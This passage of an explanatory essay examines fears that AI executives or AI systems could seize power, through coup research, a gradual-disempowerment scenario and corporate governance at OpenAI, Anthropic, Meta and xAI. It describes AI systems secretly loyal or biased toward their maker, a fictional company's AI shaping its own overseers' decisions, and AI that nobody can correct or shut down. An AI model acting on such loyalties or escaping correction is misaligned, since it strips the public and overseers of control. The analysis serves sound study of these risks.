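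Culture could drift in the same way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read and pass ideas to one another, an idea could keep spreading even while doing people a great deal of harm. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody, themselves included, has a convincing plan for preventing all this.

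*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar case using the example of oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their people because their revenue comes from oil. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes gains little from building schools, and the same could be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the corporate tax share rises toward the Saudi oil share.

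They also predict that it would begin with companies hiring fewer junior staff, then none. AI would then replace managers from the bottom up until only the top executives were left. In some companies, the board might eventually replace them with AI too.

Their own evidence shows that rulers have choices. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a prosperous democracy.

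The political scientists who made the comparison, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, think rulers spend money on their people when they feel threatened. This makes the comparison less comforting, because an oil-rich sultan still needs human soldiers and has to worry about a revolt. A ruler with a loyal robot army would not, so the machines in Davidson and colleagues' report could remove the pressure that has made some oil states generous.

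*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual accounts for assuming that AI would progress without interruption while people steadily lost power. The assumption does need defending, because advanced chips come from an intricate international supply chain, which a society might not be able to maintain if its economy and government were breaking down. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the economy might thrive by every usual measure but stop serving people. That answer works for the milder version of their theory, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, but it is weaker if the damage reaches the institutions that AI depends on.

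Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, has since combined the two lines of research. She describes power grabs, enormous wealth and the loss of people's ability to understand events as processes that reinforce one another. In her main scenario, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Apex's AI systems, which are subtly biased toward the company, write most of the council's proposals and then evaluate them. Citizens who are uneasy about a merger consult AI advisers that mostly run on models from Apex or its partner. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

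Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and summarized Hadshar's warning that power can concentrate gradually, without a coup. Courts and elections work at human speed and might not keep up if AI made everything else move much faster.

### Objections and replies

*Competitors catch up.* A company head would need a long lead over competitors to stage a coup, and leads in AI have been short. The best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only some months behind the frontier. Davidson and colleagues supply some of the evidence against their own argument. The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If computing prices stay the same, matching last year's best model costs about 13 percent as much as building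 this year's. Only four organizations trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty did in the next few years.

They reply that a few months could be decisive once AI is improving itself, and that the leading company could use its advantage to buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone 100 million chips to run it on. The Dahomey plotters had no technological lead, but a company with a small lead would face competitors with nearly equal AI, who could expose the company or help the government. Hadshar accepts that an intelligence explosion might not happen or might fizzle out, and that competition could spread good AI widely.

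The objection is strong when the threat is a lone company and progress continues at roughly its present pace, but it is much weaker when the threat is people's own government. A president who wanted obedient officials could use a model that every other country also had, if it were good enough to do the officials' jobs and would follow his orders.

Coups fail for reasons that AI doesn't remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. A usurper in Washington would face fifty state governments, millions of armed citizens, courts, foreign powers and investors who might sell everything. People obey governments partly because they consider them legitimate, and robots can't supply legitimacy. Robots also need factories, spare parts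 and electricity.

Davidson and colleagues can answer some of this. Machines could do the strikers' jobs, and enough surveillance and force might make people's consent unnecessary, as Carlson feared. But that requires armies to have bought large numbers of fully autonomous robots, or a company to have built them unnoticed. Until then, an executive who declared himself head of state would probably be arrested the same day.

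The route through elected office is more plausible because it has happened repeatedly without AI. The report names Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies whose leaders weakened the checks on their own power. Such damage can still be corrected, as when Polish voters removed their government in 2023. AI would have to make such a recovery much harder, perhaps by replacing the officials who count votes and enforce court rulings, and this is still a prediction.

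*Fear of a coup is useful to people who want power.* A president can say that his enemies are plotting a coup with AI, and use that as a reason to install his own allies in the army and the AI companies. After part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, far more than could have taken part. An AI executive can use the same fear as a reason to keep the best models to himself. In the report's story, Reeves takes over the army because he doesn't trust the Pentagon with it.

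Davidson and colleagues say that someone might seize power in the sincere belief that the alternative was a catastrophe, and they advise governments not to merge AI projects unless other risks make it necessary. Hadshar warns that badly executed plans could backfire. A good way to judge any precaution against a coup is to ask whether it also limits the person proposing it. For example, a president who requires several officials to approve every order to a robot army reduces his own power, while one who merely replaces a commander with a friend increases it.

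### The populist and research accounts compared

Some of the research sounds a lot like *War Room*. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future America that still holds elections, in which voters choose whoever offers the nicest material benefits while "a small group of oligarchs" decides foreign policy and investment. Carlson's monologue about government checks describes much the same future, but the two accounts differ on almost every point that could be verified.

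| | Populist account | Coup research | Research without a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Billionaire executives, as a class | One person or a small group in a company, a government or an army | Perhaps the owners of AI, perhaps no human being |
| How they gain it | Money, lobbying, media platforms and the replacement of workers | Obedient or secretly loyal machines, and AI that nobody else has | Competition that pushes people out of work and decisions |
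| Whether they need bad intentions | Critics usually assume greed or a wish to rule | Only by the end, since a leader may begin with modest aims | No |
| What evidence supports it | Fortunes, donations, lobbying and the executives' own words | Past coups, computing forecasts, tests of AI models and invented scenarios | Oil states, economic history and reasoning about incentives |

Populists overlook some of the people who could use AI to take power. Bannon wants Trump to restrain the AI companies, but Davidson and colleagues would treat any president as a potential threat, along with the executives. A president already commands an army, while Altman would first have to gain control of one. Left-wing critics who focus on billionaires also overlook generals.

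Davidson and colleagues' research on AI-enabled coups does not depend on AI leaders acting together as a class. In the scenario they describe, one person seizes power alone or with a few helpers, and the other AI executives are among the first victims. The feud between Musk and Altman would not reassure the researchers if one of them got far enough ahead of the other.

The accounts overlap most in how power changes hands. Populists and researchers both say that AI could make workers dispensable and that wealth can buy political influence. Populists mainly describe influence that exists now, such as donations and access to the White House. The researchers' argument depends mostly on machines that don't exist yet, which could do work that a rich executive must now find people willing to do for money.

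The researchers put much less weight on leaders' character. In the coup stories, a leader's good character can fail slowly, as when Reeves starts by worrying about a war. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it makes almost no difference, because a kind executive who refuses to replace people loses to a competitor who replaces them. If the researchers are right, the public could lose its power to AI builders or their machines even if Soares is correct that many of those builders want to cure cancer.

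Bannon and Hightower have the advantage of talking about real people, whose donations, lobbying and promises anyone can look up. That evidence shows the executives are influential, but it can't show they will be able to rule. The researchers better explain how executives might come to rule, and give figures that others can dispute. But the full-scale coups they describe are fictional, and Hadshar says her scenario isn't about any real company. Experiments with existing models have found slanted investment advice and some reluctance to discuss a company's scandals.

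## Whether AI leaders want godlike power

Davidson and colleagues don't accuse any executive of planning a coup. Bannon and Duran go further by claiming to know what these men want, which requires evidence about particular people. The best evidence is what executives wrote to one another when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Their public statements are less reliable, because investors, regulators and rivals are listening. Reports of what employees said in private are weaker still, since the listener chooses what to repeat and may have misunderstood it. Conduct is the hardest to interpret, because very different motives can lead to the same conduct.

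### The OpenAI emails

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity he had helped found into a business that enriched them. The court filings included years of the founders' emails. In September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise the enormous sums they thought they needed. Musk wanted to run it and own most of it. On September 20 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman.

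Sutskever told Musk that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he didn't want that, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to Musk. The founders had set out to avoid an "AGI dictatorship," which Musk feared Hassabis would create. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but thought it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

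Sutskever had doubts about Altman too. He and Brockman couldn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and they had noticed that his reasons kept changing. Sutskever asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to it. Early in 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board.

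These emails are good evidence that Musk wanted to control the company and that this alarmed colleagues who knew him well. They are weaker evidence about what he wanted to do with AGI. Investors who put up most of the money often ask for control, and Musk had told the others that month that his control would be temporary. In OpenAI's account of the talks, he also spoke of his children controlling AGI one day. That suggests he wanted more than ordinary control of a startup, but the account comes from the people he was suing.

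Musk has since said something similar in public. On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, he said he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a "strong influence" over it, because shareholders might otherwise throw him out. He said he was not asking for control, but anyone worried about a coup would want the builder of a robot army to be easy to remove.

The evidence against the others is thinner. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, but this was a competitor's opinion, and the founders' emails contain nothing from Hassabis to support it. In his private diary, which also became evidence in the case, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He evidently wanted to be very rich, but many people want that and have no interest in governing anyone. Duran, who thinks democracy can't survive billionaires, might see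 little difference between wanting such wealth and wanting to rule.

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its verdict. So the trial didn't settle whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, much less whether anyone had wanted AGI for himself.

### A slide and a sales pitch

A lawsuit also brought to light an old "product vision" slide describing the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box," Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Mills dated the slide only to "several years ago" and named neither its author nor the lawsuit. Those details matter because the slide would be close to a confession if Amodei had shown it to his board as the company's purpose, but weak evidence of the leaders' aims if a product manager had written it to get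 a laugh at a planning meeting.

The phrase is also ambiguous. AI researchers have long used "box" to mean a sealed environment in which an AI system can answer questions but can't otherwise act on the world. A god in such a box could rule only if the people outside followed its advice, and if they could also tell it what advice to give, they would be the real rulers. Whoever wrote the slide may not have considered this.

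TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on a leaked document in which Anthropic told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. People raising money exaggerate, and investors like to hear about a permanent lead. But the pitch shows that Anthropic considered lasting dominance possible and was willing to offer investors a share of it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition will stop any one company from ruling.

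### What Amodei had said

In an Axios article published on November 25, 2026, Mills described a "common view inside Anthropic" that people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Later, the article calls this view a consensus "among some employees," which could be true even if only a few employees held it.

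Mills reported the argument that if AI systems can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let them take over would lead to more deaths, and so would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills quoted four of Amodei's earlier remarks as evidence that he nevertheless leaned against human control.

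In February 2026 he said in a New York Times interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake, but that society would need time to adapt. Of the four statements, only this one plainly expresses a wish. It concerns decisions in which a mistake can kill someone, such as a driver's, and doesn't mention government.

The same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies deployed them first. He was explaining why Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons, which he considered too unreliable. Without that context, the remark makes him sound much more enthusiastic about them than he was.

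In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that in biology research, AI systems would become the principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around." Many scientists would hate to work in such a laboratory, but its director would have no power over anyone outside it.

The remaining quotation comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined an economy in which AI systems would give people resources based on what the systems judged worth rewarding. This would transfer far more power than the other three, because anyone who decides other people's incomes has power over them. But Amodei listed it as one of several possibilities for a time when human labor had lost its value. He thought the systems' judgments could derive from human values, and he warned that all the options might have serious problems.

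Mills also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions. The quotations show that he expects AI to take over a great deal of work and welcomes some of that, but not that he wants AI to govern, and none suggests that he wants to govern through it.

### The denial

In a long post on X the same day, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. That phrase came from Axios's headline, which went well beyond the surrender of "some decision-making power" that Mills had reported, so that claim was easy to deny.

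*Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* (Nash, 2026) also quotes him as calling government by AI "a terrible idea" and comparing it to autocracy. He wrote that people since ancient Greece have defended autocracy by claiming that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but said that even if it were true, society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." This is a good reply to the argument from self-driving cars. A machine that makes excellent decisions has no right to govern people who haven't agreed to it, just as an excellent surgeon has no right to operate on people who refuse.

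Amodei distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought automation would save lives in many cases but might also cause serious job losses, alienation or a loss of control. He said it could make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI for those reasons, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

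The distinction is clear when the task is driving a car, but much less clear when a state lets an AI system decide which prisoners to release on parole, because the state has then both automated a task and given the system power over the prisoners. Enough such changes could add up to the gradual handover that Ball described.

Building the next AI system raises the same difficulty, because whoever shapes the goals of future systems may determine who later holds power. Amodei accepted that this kind of work might need limits, and said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he didn't say where the limit should be or address his earlier remarks. Anthropic had already told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the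 contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version of Claude sped up work on the next.

Amodei argued that if he had favored government by AI, he would have said so, as he had with many other unpopular opinions. This argument has some weight because he has predicted mass unemployment and named AI companies among the potential tyrants. But Anthropic had been a public company for only six days, and its shares fell slightly below their offering price on the day he posted. A chief executive who did want machines to govern would have had strong reasons to deny it that week. Axios stood by the report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

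### The rivals' remarks

Other executives had been distancing themselves from the idea for weeks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. These two views are compatible, but Wang's job is to help Meta build that superintelligence.

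Altman said earlier in November that asking people to give up "all agency and control" in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch." The objection is odd because it concerns how the offer would sound to customers. He has also called a handover a terrible idea, which is almost exactly what Amodei said. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing over decisions because it was adding to a public backlash against the whole industry. An executive worried about that backlash would reject a handover in public whatever he thought of it.

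Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, and reposted Amodei's denial with the comment "Interesting." He presumably doesn't want people to end up like pets, since he has also backed technology to link human brains with computers so that people can keep some advantage.

Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning." He said they repeated slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and competes with Anthropic, sided with Amodei against the slogans. The complaint is fair, because all these companies sell agents that do more each year with less supervision, and they build them in much the same way whatever their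 leaders say about human agency. For the same reason, Amodei's own statements about democracy are poor evidence of what he would do if he could ignore it.

### Tegmark's "code phrase"

The day before the Axios report, Novara Media published a much more serious accusation from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to superintelligence. He said that after a few drinks, Anthropic employees often talk to him about "overthrowing the US government and taking over the world."

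Tegmark then said that the employees tend not to use such words and instead use "the code phrase 'alignment without control,'" according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Staff Openly Talk About ‘Taking Over the World’* (2026). By his own account, the employees talked about alignment without control, and overthrowing the government was his interpretation of that phrase.

His interpretation has some basis. An aligned AI system that humans didn't control would have good goals, but nobody could correct it or shut it down. If it were also superintelligent, nobody could overrule it, including the American government, which would have lost its authority to a machine. Tegmark described the result as "Anthropic's machine-god running Earth," with everybody else left to hope it would be nice.

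But people can accept that something will happen, or even welcome it, without plotting to bring it about by force. An engineer might believe that nobody can control a superintelligence for long, and conclude that giving it good values is the best remaining hope. The phrase may also have meant much less. Blake (2026) says in *Anthropic IPO Clouds AI Earth Control Debate* that policy specialists normally use it for AI that stays safe without constant human steering, but gives no examples.

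As Novara reported the interview, Tegmark didn't name the employees, say how many there were or quote a full sentence from any of them. He also had a campaign to promote. Still, the sources Mills interviewed described a similar belief, that people will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Together, the two reports make it likely that some Anthropic employees are comfortable with AI that people don't control, but neither is evidence of a planned coup.

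Novara's headline described the employees as talking "openly," although Tegmark's point was that they spoke in code. Futurism's headline attributed the story to an MIT professor but also described the employees "talking about overthrowing the government" after a few drinks. In the article, *MIT Professor Says After a Few Drinks, Anthropic Employees Start Talking*, Landymore (2026) called the claims "extraordinary" but thought they fitted an industry in which many people sincerely believe they are creating a machine god. That fit makes the story easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that the story is true.

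The story reached Russia within four days. Life.ru, which receives money from the Russian digital ministry, used the Russian word for "coup" in the headline of *Физик Тегмарк заявил о разговорах сотрудников Anthropic о госперевороте в США* (2026), although Tegmark had said that the employees avoid that word. Век's *Тегмарк заявил что сотрудники Anthropic обсуждают свержение правительства США* (2026) translated "alignment without control" as "unity without control." That phrase sounds conspiratorial, and it gave Russian readers no way to tell that the employees had been discussing the values of AI systems. The article did report that the company had not confirmed the story.

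Novara had asked Anthropic for comment, and Blake found no public response by the day of publication. A spokesperson told Axios, for its article the next day, that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A company that does this is not, for now, building AI without control. But the statement describes how Anthropic trains Claude today, and employees can hope for something different later.

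### *The MisAnthropic Statement*

Six days before the Novara interview, and the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Tegmark had joined a broader attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists about 90 supporters by name, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, Soares, Torres and Joe Allen of *War Room*. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

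The signatories say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that people must reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

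Calling it an attempt makes this a claim about what Anthropic wants. The last few words leave open whether its leaders sincerely believe they are serving the greater good, so even people who trust Amodei's intentions could sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes different wording, possibly from an earlier draft, that condemns a "bid for technological dominance." That charge is easier to support because a company can want the best technology without wanting to rule the world.

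Some of the people involved have ties to a competitor. The statement's contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of recklessly trying to "consolidate power." But most signatories, including the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, have no obvious stake.

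The Future of Life Institute gives examples of the conduct the signatories object to. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development that it considered unsafe. It had earlier withheld support from a California safety bill until legislators removed important provisions. It kept publicly warning about self-improving AI while, according to Tegmark, it boasted to prospective investors that such work was its "competitive advantage."

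These facts, if accurate, are good evidence that Anthropic acts less cautiously than it talks, but much weaker evidence of its motives. A company would behave this way if it wanted power, if it wanted money, or if its leaders sincerely feared what a less careful rival would do with a lead. Tegmark has offered two explanations. On November 18 he wrote that the AI companies were endangering everyone "to enrich themselves," and six days later he said that Anthropic's employees wanted a machine god. Both could be true, perhaps of different people, but the conduct he describes doesn't favor one over the other.

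In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely tries to infer Amodei's attitude from what he would be willing to give up. In September 2026, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. Amodei said he would, to "the right combination of governments." He then said he didn't know about handing it over but favored some kind of oversight or joint governance, which would take years to arrange. Lovely concludes that there seems to be no situation in which Amodei would fully submit to any government.

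That goes too far, because refusing to give one president a superintelligence doesn't prove that Amodei wants to rule. He said he was afraid that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and Davidson and colleagues agree. But Lovely makes a better point about timing. Amodei has written that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If it does, and joint governance takes years, he and a few other executives will be in charge in the meantime, whether or not they like it.

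### Ruling through a machine and being ruled by one

Bannon accuses AI executives of wanting to use machines to rule other people. Mills and Tegmark instead describe people who want, or at least accept, a machine that rules everyone, including its makers.

That ambition resembles Solon's more than a king's. Solon gave Athens new laws in the sixth century BC and then, according to Herodotus, went abroad for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal them. He didn't rule Athens while he was away, but he had enormous influence over how Athenians lived. The people who chose a superintelligence's values would have even more. Tegmark expects those values to be Anthropic's own. The Athenians, who had sworn to keep Solon's laws for ten years, could change them afterwards, but people who couldn't control a superintelligence might be stuck with its values forever.

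Someone who plans to give power to a good machine can also end up keeping that power himself. He has to control the machine until it is ready, and he is likely to be the judge of when that is, so he may keep putting off the handover to fix one more thing.

The evidence so far supports different suspicions about different people. Musk's emails show that he wanted personal control, though of a company. The reports about Anthropic suggest that some of its staff would accept rule by a machine that nobody owned.

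Many critics think this distinction matters little to the people being ruled. Lovely argues that a democratic process would have to start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody voted for it. That objection applies whether Amodei controls the machine or nobody does. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, gave a religious version of it when he told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

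The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a secular reason in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him may live comfortably but isn't free, because he can do as he likes only as long as his master lets him. People under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position. They might be healthy, rich and left alone, but they would have no way to protect themselves if it stopped being benevolent. Amodei accepts much the same principle when he says that good decisions can't make up for a lack of legitimacy.

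Even so, rule by a machine would probably feel very different from rule by a human. A human ruler has relatives to enrich and enemies to punish, while a machine with good values might do neither. But a machine could last indefinitely, whereas human tyrants die, and many countries have become freer afterwards.

The two dangers also require different precautions. To stop an executive from ruling through AI, inspectors would check models for secret loyalties, and the law would prevent any one person from commanding the best models alone. To stop AI from ruling by itself, legislatures and companies would have to limit which decisions they hand to it and keep the ability to take those decisions back. Even if Anthropic proved that Claude has no special loyalty to Amodei, people would still need to know whether anyone could overrule Claude.

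## Who can overrule an AI chief executive

Altman told Carlson to hold him accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules, but that means little unless somebody has the power to do so. Directors, shareholders, prosecutors, outside evaluators and employees have all tried to restrain the heads of AI companies in the past few years, with very different results.

### OpenAI's board

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to fire him, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days after the firing, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. An independent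 review later concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about AI safety.

OpenAI's board fired Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff could leave and take the skills that made the company valuable. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares. Workers used the kind of leverage that Amodei wants ordinary people to keep to protect a chief executive from the board that oversaw him. If AI replaces most of those workers, a future board might find it easier to fire the chief executive, unless the AI systems side with him.

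In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The old nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the change took effect, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. The Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board, because it holds a special class of share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

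This clears up the ambiguity in Altman's remark to Carlson about overruling "our board." The company's board can fire him, the Foundation can replace that board, and he can't dismiss either by himself, though he is a director of both. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which critics emphasize in *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the company's board. The other nine have to protect the charity's mission from the company while also being responsible for the company's success. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

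Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, an internal group assesses a model's risks and Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would therefore have to step in against a decision he had already made, while customers were waiting for the model. Its members may be willing to do that, but the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had an even stronger power, and he was back as chief executive within days.

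### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its listing in November 2026 gave 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote to a company jointly owned by its seven co-founders, including Amodei. That company holds the votes through a single special share with no claim on profits. Owners of ordinary shares, including the public, divide the other 49.9 percent. Anthropic told investors in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

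But the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A majority of directors can replace a chief executive, so the trust could have Amodei removed through the directors it elects. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

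A single vacant board seat can affect whether the trust can overrule the chief executive. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left the trust with three directors against three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have won a tied vote against the trust's directors, even though the trust supposedly controlled the board.

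The agreement that governs the trust is private, so outsiders can't read the conditions under which shareholders might change or dissolve it. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees.

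The listing also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, because one body elects most of the board. Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A separate board committee on safety and risk has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust.

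Like Altman and Amodei, the people who oversee them are unelected. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. This can be useful, since overseers who don't have to please investors are freer to turn down a profitable launch. But neither the public nor the shareholders can replace overseers who do nothing.

A public benefit corporation has a duty to the public, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. In a private company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, 2 percent would have cost about $35 billion. The listing that gave founders their 50.1 percent therefore also allowed thousands more investors to take the directors to court, though ordinary users of Claude still can't.

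Suppliers have a different kind of influence over Anthropic, through contracts that govern what it pays and when it can draw on promised financing. Two of them, Amazon and Google, also own 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company, without votes on general matters. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months of September 30, 2026, but notes that having contractual rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Commitments this large do make Anthropic answerable to others, but they push it to bring in revenue, which often means releasing a model sooner.

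### Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls about 61 percent of its votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). On October 20, 2026, he used his votes to approve a new class of non-voting stock, which would let him sell shares without giving up control. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) records that entities he controls, with 56.1 percent of the votes, gave written consent that day. Meta held no shareholder meeting and told the other shareholders they did not need to do anything.

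A special committee of independent directors had recommended the plan, so Zuckerberg didn't act entirely alone. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that other shareholders have sued to block it, saying he "has always been fixated with his control." They have some reason for hope. Facebook, as the company was then called, proposed similar shares in 2016. Investors couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, so they sued, and the company abandoned the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which he was due to testify.

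Musk has the most control of any of them. He held about 82.4 percent of the votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, after it went public, according to Fortune (2026). Only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that class. As large pension funds complained in a letter described by Fortune, he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. Anyone worried by the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed an "AGI dictatorship" should find this more troubling than Musk's remarks about robots, because he now has the kind of control over an AI company that the other founders refused him.

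It is fair to call Musk unaccountable to shareholders, and nearly as fair to say it of Zuckerberg. The description fits Altman and Amodei less well, because each has a board that could remove him without his consent. But giving shareholders more votes wouldn't necessarily make any of these companies safer, since most people buy shares to make money.

### Less regulated than a sandwich shop

Tegmark has said that American AI companies are less regulated than a sandwich shop. A sandwich shop usually needs a health permit before it opens, and an inspector can turn up unannounced and close the shop that day if she finds rats in the kitchen. No American law gives any official the same powers over frontier AI models.

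Some laws apply specifically to these companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first in the United States. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is broader and tougher than either state law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
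| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
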